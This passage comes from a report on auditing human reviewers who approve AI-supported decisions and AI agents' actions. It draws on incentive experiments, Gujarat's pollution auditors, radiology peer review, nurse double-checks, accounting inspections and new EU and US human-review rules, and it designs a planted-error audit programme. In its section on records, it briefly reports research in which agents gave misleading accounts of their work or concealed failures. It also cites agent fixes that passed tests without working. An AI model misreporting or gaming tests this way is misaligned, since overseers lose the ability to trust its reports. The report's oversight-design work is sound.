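Suppose a right answer earns 6p, a wrong one costs nothing, and the effort is worth 1p. The last term is then about 17 percentage points, so someone who would be right 90% of the time working alone does better to accept the answer of an AI that is right 75% of the time. An extra payment of *c* ÷ *h*, or 1.1p, for each problem the person solves correctly alone removes this incentive. A larger payment would give them an incentive to ignore an AI that is more accurate than they are.

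Holstein and colleagues tested the idea on 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted pictures. For each picture, they saw the AI's answer and confidence, then chose whether to accept the answer or solve the problem themselves. One group earned 6p for every correct answer. The second earned 3p per correct answer, plus a flat 3p bonus for each picture they solved correctly themselves. The third also earned 3p per correct answer, plus a 6p bonus for solving a picture themselves, but only when the AI's confidence was low. People could earn the bonuses even if their answer matched the AI's.

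| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Correct, all pictures | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct, pictures where people beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Pictures completed in five minutes | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses clearly made people accept fewer of the AI's answers, but it is much less certain that they improved accuracy. The targeted bonus raised accuracy by only 0.09 standard deviations overall and by 0.25 on the pictures where people beat the AI. With 60 people in each group, even the larger difference could easily be due to chance. Holstein and colleagues report both differences as highly significant, apparently because of the way they weighted participants.

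The flat bonus also encouraged people to collect money for work they hadn't done. They often chose to solve a picture themselves and then gave the AI's answer anyway, at a rate of 45% with the flat bonus and 17% with no bonus. Some of these people must have reached the same answer honestly, but others wrote that they had done it for the money.

The targeted bonus also increased mental strain, and people completed 7% fewer pictures than those without a bonus. Multiplying the averages suggests that they got about 15.4 pictures right in five minutes, compared with 16.3 without a bonus. Such a bonus would be a poor choice for sorting photographs, but perhaps a good one for approving payments, where one mistake can cost more than many minutes of work. An employer would also need an AI system whose confidence reliably predicts its mistakes.

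### Rewards and penalties of equal value

If people responded only to the expected penalty, as in the earlier calculation, a reward for passing an audit would work as well as a penalty of the same expected value for failing. Henderson (2024), in *Auditing with Rewards for Honesty and Punishments for Cheating*, tested this on more than 800 online workers. Each saw a virtual coin land heads and could earn about 50 cents more by reporting tails. Groups differed in their chance of being audited and in whether they faced a reward for honesty, a penalty for lying, or both.

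| Chance of audit | Consequence | Share who lied |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 23.8% |
| 1% | $1 penalty | 15.4% |
| 1% | $1 reward | 27.1% |
| 10% | $1 penalty | 10.5% |
| 10% | $1 reward | 34.1% |
| 1% | $10 reward | 15.7% |
| 1% | $10 reward or $1 penalty | 6.8% |

Henderson set the basic payments so that a 10% chance of a $1 reward and a 10% chance of a $1 penalty left people with the same average earnings from honesty and from lying. Yet more than three times as many people lied when the audit could bring a reward as when it could bring a penalty. The small rewards may have made people less honest than no audit, though this could be chance. The large reward worked best when combined with a penalty.

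Lying paid better on average in every version of the task, so a purely self-interested person would always have lied. Most people didn't. Perhaps a small penalty reminded them that lying was wrong, while a small reward made honesty seem like something to trade for money. Henderson considers several explanations and finds that none fits all the results. People also did the task only once, for two minutes, and cheating meant telling a deliberate lie. An approver who stops reading may not feel dishonest, so a penalty may be less effective at reminding them that they are doing something wrong.

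An employer shouldn't assume from this evidence that a small bonus for clean audits is a kinder version of a small penalty, though other forms of bonus can help. In *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors*, Flory, Leibbrandt and List (2016) ran a field experiment with more than 80 call-centre workers. Paying workers based on their performance relative to each other raised productivity but also caused considerable cheating and sabotage of colleagues. An unexpected bonus substantially reduced this misbehaviour. An employer can't make surprise bonuses routine, because staff would come to expect them, but it can avoid ranking approvers against each other for pay.

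### Side effects and how to spot them

Approvers who fear an audit may reject anything doubtful, which is called defensive rejection. Social Security judges had a reason to do this when their agency mainly reviewed the claims they granted. Tetlock and Mellers use signal detection theory to show that pressure, like the planted tumours, can make people more willing to reject items without making them better at telling good from bad.

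A rise in the catch rate can therefore mean that approvers are checking better or only that they have become more suspicious. Suppose an approver rejects 60% of bad items and 3% of good ones, and the catch rate rises to 80% after an audit begins. In the standard version of the theory, an approver who had only become more suspicious would now reject about 10% of good items. If the approver still rejects only 3%, they have become better at telling good items from bad. Auditors can tell which change has happened by checking rejections as well as approvals.

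Defensive paperwork is harder to notice because it looks like diligence. Approvers write longer notes, or open every document for a few seconds, to have something to show the auditor. The sign is that the records improve while the catch rate on planted errors stays the same. Asking approvers later what they looked at is not a reliable check, even if they answer honestly. The airline pilots tended to remember seeing cues that were absent but that they would have expected in the situation.

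Slower work may be what the employer wanted, since approvers who were skipping items should take longer once they start reading them. The extra time is probably useful if it goes mainly to difficult items and the catch rate rises. If routine items take just as much extra time and the catch rate doesn't change, approvers are more likely hesitating or writing notes. A growing queue can also lead them to rush at the end of the day, so the auditor should compare catch rates at different hours.

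Disputes will increase too, partly because people defend decisions they have already made. The verdicts of the third person who settles disputes are therefore a better guide to whether the auditor is wrong than the number of disputes. If that person often sides with the approvers, the auditor is making mistakes. If most disputes concern the same rule, the rule probably needs rewriting. Having no disputes isn't necessarily good, since approvers may think objecting is useless or dangerous.

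### From private feedback to removal

Before responding to a failed audit, an employer should check how other approvers handled the same kind of item. If most of them miss a planted error, the likely cause is the screen, the instructions or the error itself, and correcting one person would achieve little.

If the problem lies with one approver, private feedback is the best first response. The auditor can show them the item soon after the decision and explain what they missed and which mistakes the AI system tends to make. The hiring experiment supports warning people about system errors, and in some hospitals, hand-washing improved only once individual staff received feedback. Feedback also does little harm to an honest approver if the auditor turns out to be wrong.

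The next step for an approver who is trying but keeps missing errors is to judge some items alongside a colleague. The Seattle food inspectors found more violations after a programme like this. An approver with too many items needs a smaller queue instead.

If the failures continue, the employer should gather more evidence before imposing a penalty. For example, it could plant one error each working day for four weeks, or 20 in all, and flag any approver who misses nine or more. Someone who catches 80% of errors has about a 1% chance of missing that many, while someone who catches 30% is almost certain to. The rule would still wrongly flag about two of every 200 careful approvers, so someone should look at the missed items before the employer acts on the result.

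A penalty should be small, prompt and predictable. Henderson's results suggest that even a modest penalty can matter, though a €1 penalty in the coin-sorting experiment did not improve the quality of the work. An employer could withhold a bonus for a month, much as the fundraising company made weekly deductions, or require a second person to confirm the approver's riskier decisions. A second confirmation also protects the people a mistake would harm, even if the approver doesn't become more careful.

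The last step is to take away the person's authority to approve, which needn't mean dismissing them. None of these experiments tested whether removing one approver makes the others more careful. The stronger reason to remove someone is that if they still approve bad items after feedback, help and a penalty, their review isn't protecting anyone. If the employer confirms deliberate sabotage or fabricated checks, it can skip the earlier steps. It should also review the person's past approvals, starting with those whose effects it can still undo.

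## When the auditors themselves stop checking

Removing an approver because of a failed audit makes sense only if the auditor looked at the items. Auditors have much the same reasons to stop looking as approvers do. If 1% of approvals are wrong, an auditor who passes everything is right 99% of the time. At that rate, an auditor who reviews 20 approvals a day would see a real error about once a week. If the approvers are careful and only 0.2% of their approvals are wrong, the auditor would see one about every five weeks.

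Auditors also usually know someone has already approved the item. The approver may be a friend, a senior colleague or a client who pays for the audit. A low error count pleases the approver, the manager and often the people above them, as the 94% accuracy rate at the Board of Veterans' Appeals did. People harmed by a bad approval would want a stricter audit, but they seldom know an audit took place.

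### Auditors paid by the plants they inspect

The best evidence on how to make auditors honest comes from a two-year experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification over an inaccurate report. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and the average fee was about 24,000 rupees. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000,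 so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The researchers sent engineers from independent colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same places, which is called a back-check. For particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, the auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors reported 73% of plants as just under the limit, at 75–100% of it, compared with 19% in the back-checks. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

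The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor who was only covering up for polluters would have no reason to make a clean plant look dirtier, so some auditors were probably rubber-stamping, writing down a safe number without measuring anything.

The researchers randomly chose 233 of the 473 plants in the experiment for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. Under the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers made unannounced back-checks on a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

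By the end of the second year, false reports of compliance were about 80% less common under the new system. Some continued, since auditors still reported 39% of plants as just under the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power over 70% of the time when it found a plant at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when a plant was slightly over. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The average also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give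 good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system than under the old one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. An employer with lax auditors should look at who chooses and pays them before concluding that it hired the wrong people.

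### Which part of the reform worked

Duflo and colleagues tested the reform as one package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Two comparisons offer some clues, though neither was randomised. When pay for accuracy began, reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation under the new system, with no similar jump under the old one. Audit firms that had recently had a surprise back-check at an old-system plant also reported more accurately at such plants.

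The money alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per audit than taking no measurements. In the second year, the gap between the highest and lowest pay was only 17,500 rupees, so on these averages an auditor who cared only about that year's income would still have earned more by inventing the readings. Auditors may also have feared losing future assignments or their certification, and they no longer had a client who could replace them for reporting the truth.

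Employers who copy the 20% back-check rate, like those who copy the call centres' audit rate, shouldn't expect the same result where errors are rarer. More than 40% of the readings at old-system plants were over the limit, so if an auditor had passed everything, 20% back-checks would have caught a false pass about once in every 11 readings. If 1% of approvals are wrong, the same rate would catch one in every 500 approvals. The engineers also had instruments, whereas someone who back-checks an approval often has only their own opinion to compare it with.

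The experiment lasted two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors. The state government adopted the reforms in January 2015, according to a later research summary by Duflo and colleagues.

India has since created a national scheme, but it isn't yet clear how closely it will follow Gujarat's. The Environment Audit Rules, issued in August 2025, set up a system for certifying and registering environmental auditors, according to the *Corporate Affairs Bulletin* (2025). Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* describes randomly assigning auditors only as a possibility. At the end of December 2025, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change was still choosing an agency to run the scheme.

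### Radiologists who score their colleagues

Radiologists have also found very few mistakes when reviewing each other's work, though they don't pay each other for favourable reviews. The American College of Radiology introduced a scoring system called RADPEER in the early 2000s. When radiologists read a patient's new scan, they look at the previous one and score a colleague's report on it. The scores range from agreement to an error that the colleague should almost always have avoided. The reviewer can see what the colleague concluded and often knows who the colleague is.

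*A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* (O'Keeffe, Davis and Siminoski, 2013) describes a version of this system tried at a large Canadian practice. Reviewers agreed with 99.1% of 1,705 earlier reports and found clinically significant discrepancies in 0.6%. Other studies using the same scoring found rates between 0.2% and 3.0%. In blinded studies, radiologists have disagreed about as many as 30% of cases. Blinded studies may use harder cases and count smaller differences, so this comparison probably exaggerates the problem, but the gap is very large.

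Radiologists also skip reviews when they are busy, and O'Keeffe and colleagues think they are most likely to skip the complex cases. In the Canadian trial, software chose the cases at random to prevent this. Even so, reviewers completed only 76% of them, and one radiologist completed 26%.

A survey of more than 300 practices that used RADPEER, reported by Radiology Business, helps to explain the leniency. Radiologists had completed 41 million reviews by the time of the survey, and 92% of practices said they used the system to meet accreditation requirements. About half of the respondents cited fears about being graded by their peers, 35% felt awkward judging senior colleagues, and 31% said their practice underreported significant discrepancies. The last figure is based on opinion rather than a count, but respondents had little reason to invent underreporting at their own workplace.

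Even willing reviewers may not give useful scores. In *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings*, 21 radiologists used RADPEER to score the same set of discrepancies. Their kappa was 0.11, only slightly better than chance agreement.

Many departments have replaced scoring with peer learning, in which radiologists submit cases that others could learn from and discuss them without naming the person who made the mistake. *Transitioning to Peer Learning* (Lee, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) compared the two at a hospital network in Philadelphia. A year of scoring had produced 5 significant discrepancies. A year of peer learning produced 416 cases, but 146 of these were "great calls", which praised a colleague for spotting something difficult. The other 270 included minor mistakes, so they can't be compared directly with the 5 discrepancies. *Implementation of a Peer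 Learning Program Replacing Score-Based Peer Review* (Sharpe, Huffman and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar change, from 3 discrepancies to 36 learning opportunities a month.

Neither study tested whether patients got more accurate diagnoses. But the increase suggests that radiologists had known about many mistakes they weren't reporting. In Philadelphia, radiologists worried at first that the new records would count against them, and the department's chair had to assure them that nobody would use the cases to calculate error rates.

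Peer learning can't show how often a radiologist is wrong, because people choose which cases to submit. Departments may not have lost much by dropping the old scores. According to *Optimizing Professional Practice Evaluation to Enable a Nonpunitive Learning Health System Approach*, those scores very rarely identified a poor performer. An employer who needs both measurement and learning could run a small blind audit to measure error rates and hold a separate discussion of mistakes that has no effect on anyone's pay.

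Most radiologists have moved towards peer learning, but many want it to be more standardised, according to a survey described in Health Imaging's *Most radiologists have moved toward peer learning, but many want more standardization*. In mid-2026, the American College of Radiology's *RADPEER* page advertised RADPEER QI, a replacement that combines scoring with peer learning.

### Nurses who check together

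In many hospitals, two nurses must check certain medicines before a patient receives them. Like an auditor, the second nurse is there to catch what the first one missed, though this check happens before the action rather than afterwards.

*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2020) reports observations of 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of those doses. Nurses completed some kind of double check for 93.5% of them, so a manager who looked only at whether two nurses had checked would have seen high compliance. But only 36 of the checks, or 1%, were independent. In nearly all the others, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as what the dose should be.

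These checks had no detectable benefit. Where policy required a double check, errors were about as common when nurses fully completed it as when they didn't. The estimate is imprecise because nurses skipped or only partly completed the check for just 231 doses. It is compatible with anything from a 35% reduction in the odds of an error to a 21% increase. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

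Only 36 checks were independent, too few to judge whether independent checks work. A second person may still help when the check is voluntary. For medicines that the policy didn't require nurses to double-check, PCHSS's *Let me double check. Or, maybe, let me not…*, a summary from an Australian health research centre, reports 29 errors per 100 doses when nurses chose to double-check and 37 when they didn't. Nurses may have asked for help when they had a real doubt, which would have given both nurses a reason to look. But because they chose when to ask, the doses they checked may have differed in other ways.

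Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, reviewed 14 studies of why nurses skip or weaken double-checks. The reasons include interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse. According to earlier research they discuss, each nurse may also rely on the other to catch the mistake, and junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague. Zhao and colleagues recommend requiring double-checks mainly in riskier situations and giving nurses the time and staff to check independently. They also point out that many studies count a documented second check as compliance, whether or not it was independent. An employer that requires two signatures on an audit could likewise mistake the second signature for an independent check. It would do better to make the second audit a blind re-decision.

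### Accounting firms before and after 2002

Large American accounting firms used to review each other's quality controls every three years. The reviewers were competitors, which might have made them strict, but each firm also knew that another would soon review it. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a clean review shortly after Enron, an energy company that Andersen had audited, went bankrupt in December 2001. A review of a firm's general procedures can't guarantee that every audit is sound, so this case doesn't prove that the reviewers were careless. Still, no large firm ever failed in more than two decades of these reviews, so the firms had very little to fear from them.

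In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which put the auditors of public companies under a new non-profit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The regulator decides who may audit these companies and can investigate and fine auditors.

The regulator's inspectors find far more problems than the firms did. In 2023, they concluded that the auditor had too little evidence to support its opinion in 46% of the audits they examined. In 2024 the figure was 39%. The regulator picks many of the audits because they look risky, and an auditor can gather too little evidence about accounts that are correct, so these figures don't mean that nearly half of company accounts are wrong.

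The results have continued to improve. *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) reports better audit quality across a broad range of firms in 2025, and *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* (Cohn, 2026) reports better results for the six largest. The audits may have improved, but gentler inspectors or easier cases could produce the same numbers. One way to tell would be to check how often companies later have to correct accounts that their auditors had approved. That check will matter more if the regulator's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, changes the inspections as he plans (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*).

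The reform also left the original conflict of interest largely in place, because companies still choose and pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US securities regulator testified in favour of forcing companies to change auditors periodically, but the Act did not require it. Public inspectors can be compromised too, as the leak of inspection plans to KPMG showed.

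### Who audits the auditors' auditors

Gujarat's back-checkers could have taken bribes, so in principle someone should have checked them as well, and then someone else should have checked that person. Adding layers is cheap, because each one reviews only a sample of the layer below. But each layer also sees fewer errors. Suppose an approver who rubber-stamps handles 10,000 items, of which 1% are bad:

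| | Items reviewed | Bad items among them, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Approver | 10,000 | 100 |
| Auditor, reviewing 5% of the approvals | 500 | 5 |
| Back-checker, repeating 20% of the audits | 100 | 1 |
| Second back-checker, repeating 20% of the back-checks | 20 | 0.2 |

The last reviewer in this chain will usually find nothing, whether everyone else was careful or nobody was. The employer therefore learns almost nothing about whether the auditors are checking by adding more layers of the same kind.

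The chain of reviewers can end at a layer whose work is checked against something other than another reviewer's opinion. The simplest option is to mix known errors into the auditor's sample. If the employer adds 40 to the 500 approvals, an auditor who catches 80% of errors will find about 32 of them, and one who passes everything will find none. A computer can score the results. Rahman's scheme for motivating a monitor also relies on planted cases.

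Someone still has to write the 40 errors, and that person could make a mistake or leak the answers. But several people can check 40 items together and argue about them until they are satisfied, which they could not do with 10,000.

Later events can also show whether the auditor was right. A supplier may turn out not to exist, or a patient whose scan two radiologists called normal may be found to have had a tumour. O'Keeffe and colleagues call comparison with the patient's eventual outcome the definitive test of a radiologist's work, but say it would be too slow and expensive for the whole field. An employer could instead follow up a few dozen audited items each year. It should choose them before knowing their outcomes, because otherwise it will mostly learn about the ones that went badly wrong.

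People affected by a decision can provide another check by appealing. They have a strong reason to look for mistakes and don't depend on the auditor for their job. The employer can track how often an independent body overturns decisions that its auditors passed. But decisions that nobody appeals may still be wrong, as at the Board of Veterans' Appeals.

Some judgements have no factual answer to check against. Two careful people may permanently disagree about which of two AI answers is more helpful, or whether an expense was reasonable. Even in radiology, where there is often a fact to discover, accurate and reliable error rates have been hard to obtain, according to *Improving the Reliability of Peer Review Without a Gold Standard* (Äijö, Elgort and colleagues, 2024). Independent blind judges can still show whether auditors apply a standard consistently, but more judges with the same training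 won't discover a misconception they all share. For judgements without a factual answer, an employer can honestly report how often its auditors agree, but not how accurate they are.

Most disputed decisions contain parts that someone can verify. It may be impossible to prove that an expense was reasonable, but an employer can check whether the receipt matched the amount and whether the auditor opened it. Testing these parts will identify an auditor who isn't checking, even though it won't settle the disagreement.

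### How to recognise an audit that has become a formality

An audit that finds almost no errors is suspicious only if it should have found some. Radiology Business' *Why radiologists should think twice about RADPEER and consider nonrandom peer review* describes a department where ten radiologists reviewed nearly 1,700 randomly selected cases in a year and found no significant discrepancies. At the 0.4% rate that one large RADPEER study reported, they should have found about seven, and the chance of finding none would be roughly one in a thousand. Radiologists in the same department also submitted cases with diagnostic errors to a regular conference, so the department was making some mistakes.

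In the Canadian trial, reviewers found nothing wrong with 385 mammograms, which is much less surprising. RADPEER's pilot had found significant discrepancies in about 0.1% of mammograms, and at that rate reviewers would have a 68% chance of finding none in 385. But the 0.1% came from the same kind of lenient review, so it may be too low. Auditors should estimate the expected number of errors from planted errors or blind re-decisions, rather than from the audit's own history.

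Findings that hardly vary from month to month are another warning sign. If an auditor reviews 300 items a month and 5% are wrong, they should find about 15 errors a month on average, and usually between 8 and 22. The chance of finding between 14 and 16 every month for a year is less than one in a million. An auditor with such a record may be working to an informal quota, or stopping once they have found enough to look diligent. The Gujarat auditors' readings were also unnaturally regular, with nearly three-quarters of plants just inside the limit. Averages over thousands of items vary much less, so this test works best on individual auditors' monthly figures.

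The most serious sign is a gap between the audit's results and what outsiders find. As with the Board of Veterans' Appeals' accuracy rate, the comparison is fair only if both cover the same items, or at least similar ones. In Gujarat, the auditors and the engineers measured the same plants within weeks of each other, so the gap between 7% and 59% is hard to explain innocently.

An auditor's record can look suspicious by chance or normal despite carelessness. As with approvers, the quickest way to find out whether an auditor is still checking is to plant a few obvious errors in the next batch.

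## Auditing approvals of AI agents' actions and AI-supported decisions

New rules in Europe and the United States give legal weight to human review of AI-supported decisions, so employers may soon need evidence to convince a regulator, as well as themselves, that their approvers are actually checking what they approve.

### What the law accepts as human review

In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used in employment, education and credit assessment. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), these overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's outputs, stay alert to automation bias, and override or reverse its decisions. The National Law Review reports that the requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment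 that came into force in July postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems.

Article 14 covers whether overseers can intervene, but it sets no test for showing that someone properly reviewed a particular loan or job application.

Colorado comes closer to such a test. Its law on automated decision-making takes effect on January 1, 2027 and covers decisions about jobs, loans, housing, healthcare and several other matters when an AI tool materially influences them. The state's Attorney General adopted rules in November. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the rules, under which Colorado presumes that a score, ranking or recommendation influenced a decision if the employer reviewed that output before or while deciding.

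In one example from the rules, a hiring manager interviews every candidate and reads their work samples, but also looks at their AI scores. The presumption still applies, though the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of that review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else can't rebut it.

An employer can rebut the presumption by showing that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information other than the AI's output, and had enough time, authority and expertise to do so. Decisions that went against the AI's output also count as evidence. One of two draft standards in the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) gave another example of such evidence, a judgement the decision-maker recorded before seeing the output.

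The presumption determines whether the law covers the decision, not whether the decision was fair. If it does, a rejected candidate can ask for a person to review the decision, and AI "may not assist" in that review. The employer must also explain what part the AI tool and any human reviewers played. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) offered sample wording in which "a human reviewer verified the outcome of the decision". An employer that has never audited its reviewers can't be sure such a sentence is true.

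It isn't clear how much evidence Colorado will require in practice. Staney notes that the rules are adopted but not yet final, that employers get 60 days to fix a violation, and that a court has paused enforcement while it considers a challenge by the AI company xAI. The state has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise doesn't bind the state and doesn't define those terms.

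California's rules, which also take effect on January 1, apply only when a business makes a significant decision without human involvement. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains that a reviewer counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

These are all tests of the review process, and none sets a minimum catch rate. The participants in the heart-sound experiment might well have passed, since they listened to every recording and could overrule the machine, but their accuracy fell to 58%. An employer that wants its reviewers to catch errors will have to measure more than the law requires.

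The Colorado and California rules also give employers a reason to prefer a lenient audit. A finding that reviewers look only at the AI's score would undermine an employer's claim of independent review. The Board of Veterans' Appeals had a similar conflict of interest. Because disagreement with the AI counts as evidence in Colorado, an employer might encourage reviewers to overrule it occasionally to create such evidence.

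### How developers oversee their agents

These state laws wouldn't normally apply to a developer who lets an agent edit a file, because the edit doesn't decide whether anyone gets a job or a loan. Employers therefore have more freedom in how they supervise agents, but less guidance.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly use software agents at work. The developers restricted or configured an agent before giving it a task, worked out a plan with it, watched it work, and reviewed the result afterwards. The sample is small, and 12 of the 17 worked for the same company as the researchers, so the interviews are better evidence of how developers oversee agents than of how common each practice is.

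An approval log records only part of the work of overseeing an agent. A developer who has confined an agent to one folder and agreed to a detailed plan may have good reason to approve the next ten commands quickly. This may partly explain why Claude Code users reject so many more plans than commands.

But the developers also took shortcuts. Some treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, or assumed that code was correct because it had passed its tests. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite research on agents' software fixes that passed the tests but didn't work. An auditor should therefore compare what the agent did with the agreed plan, and check some results without relying on the same tests.

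Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse with use. People who use an agent have to supervise it while doing their own jobs, and it produces more text than they can read. Most steps need no correction, so users get little practice at correcting the agent and gradually lose track of the details. When something goes wrong, they are poorly prepared to notice it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues add that if developers train later agents on users' feedback, careless oversight could also shape how those agents behave.

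The argument is plausible, but the evidence for lasting loss of skill is weaker than the evidence for inattention. Some of the evidence for skill loss comes from other activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot. Mitchell and colleagues base several claims about coding agents on the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, and Passi worked on both papers, so the two papers aren't independent evidence.

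An employer could check whether its approvers are losing skill by repeating Ghanem's tests of competence and vigilance each year. If only vigilance falls, the approvers are probably paying less attention. If both fall, they may be losing the ability to recognise errors. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers and preserving their skills, which might include having them do some of the work without an agent.

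### What to record, and how the records can mislead

To defend a decision, an employer needs a record of it, and an audit of 2% of decisions provides no record of the other 98%. The system should therefore record every approval in enough detail for someone to reconstruct it later.

The most important record is what the approver saw. The system should save the exact screen, although this doesn't prove that the approver read it. It should also save the action that took place, because that can differ from what the screen showed. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave misleading accounts of their behaviour or concealed failures, so an auditor who has only the agent's summary may be fooled in the same way as the approver. An auditor who has only the command may blame the approver for missing something that wasn't on the screen.

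A record of which documents the approver opened is more useful for exposing skipped checks than for proving careful ones, since people can open documents without reading them. An approver who opened nothing may still have seen the evidence on a colleague's screen.

Individual response times are hard to interpret. A ten-minute response may include a phone call, or time a developer running several agents spent on another prompt, and three seconds may be enough for a familiar command. Totals are more informative, since someone who approves 100 claims in an hour can't have read 20 pages of evidence for each. But if approvers learn that any approval under ten seconds triggers a review, some will wait ten seconds before clicking.

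Written reasons can show that a decision was defensible without showing who came up with them, as with the analysts who repeated their agent's arguments. A judgement recorded before the approver sees the AI's recommendation is better evidence of independent thought, but it doesn't show whether the approver had good reasons for keeping or abandoning that judgement after seeing it.

An employer can use planted errors to help decide which records to trust. If approvers who spend longer on each item don't catch more planted errors, response time is a poor measure of checking in that office.

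### A programme for forty approvers

Suppose 40 approvers each handle 100 items a day. The employer audits a random 2% of the items, including rejections, and plants an error in one of every 200 items. A second auditor rechecks a tenth of the audits.

| | Each day | In 60 working days |
|---|---|---|
| Items handled | 4,000 | 240,000 |
| Items audited | 80 | 4,800 |
| Planted errors | 20 | 1,200 |
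| Audits back-checked | 8 | 480 |

At ten minutes each, the audits take about 13 hours a day and the back-checks another 80 minutes, so the programme needs roughly two full-time auditors. That is about 5% of the approvers' combined working time. Someone also has to write the planted errors and replace those that approvers have learned to recognise.

The auditors pick items after the approvers have decided and judge those items blind. Approvers know about the programme and learn immediately whether they caught each planted error.

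The programme would take about two weeks to identify an approver who never looks at what they approve. By then that person would have received five planted errors and missed them all. If all 40 approvers were careful and each caught 80% of errors, the chance that any of them would miss their first five would be only about 1%.

Identifying someone who checks badly would take longer. Each approver sees 30 planted errors in 60 working days, which is enough to estimate an 80% catch rate to within about 14 percentage points. If the employer looked more closely at anyone who missed 12 or more, it would flag about 1% of approvers who catch 80% of errors, but only 57% of those who catch 60%. The other 43% of that weaker group would go unnoticed for the first three months.

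Changes across the whole team would show up much sooner. Together, the approvers see 100 planted errors a week, so a fall in their average catch rate from 80% to 60% would usually be obvious within about a week. Over 60 days, the employer could also compare catch rates at different hours to see whether people get careless late in the day.

The random audit also measures wrong rejections. If approvers reject 3% of good items, the auditors would find about 140 of these mistakes in 60 days, enough to notice if fear of the audit raised the rate to 5%.

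### What the programme would miss

Suppose 1% of the real items are bad and the approvers catch 80% of them. They would still approve 8 bad items a day, or 480 in 60 days. The random audit would include about ten of those. Even if the auditors corrected all ten, the other 470 would stay approved, so the audit would correct very few of the errors unless the auditors also found and fixed a common cause.

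The audit is even less likely to include a rare disaster. If one item in 10,000 could do catastrophic damage, about 24 such items would arrive in 60 days and the approvers would approve about five. The audit would have only about a 9% chance of including any of those five. The employer should therefore audit all its riskiest approvals and use the random sample for the rest.

Planted errors can also give false reassurance because the employer can plant only the kinds it has thought of. Suppose a fifth of the real bad items are of a new kind that every approver misses. Approvers would still catch 80% of the planted errors, but only 64% of the real bad items. The random sample would include about ten of the new errors in 60 days, which gives the auditors a chance to discover the problem. But auditors and back-checkers with the same training as the approvers might miss the new errors too.

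The programme also would not show whether it had made anyone more careful, because all 40 approvers would be under it from the start. To find out, the employer could plant errors for everyone but at first limit the rest of the programme to 20 randomly chosen approvers, who would be told about it, audited and given feedback. Even then, the employer could detect only a large effect. If individual catch rates typically differ from the average by 15 percentage points, the estimated difference between the two groups after 60 days would be uncertain by about ten points either way.

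### Asking for fewer approvals

An employer could spend the same money on reducing the number of items people have to approve. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, built a prototype that did this for a coding agent. A small AI model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person (Vorwerck, 2026, *Running auto mode in production*).

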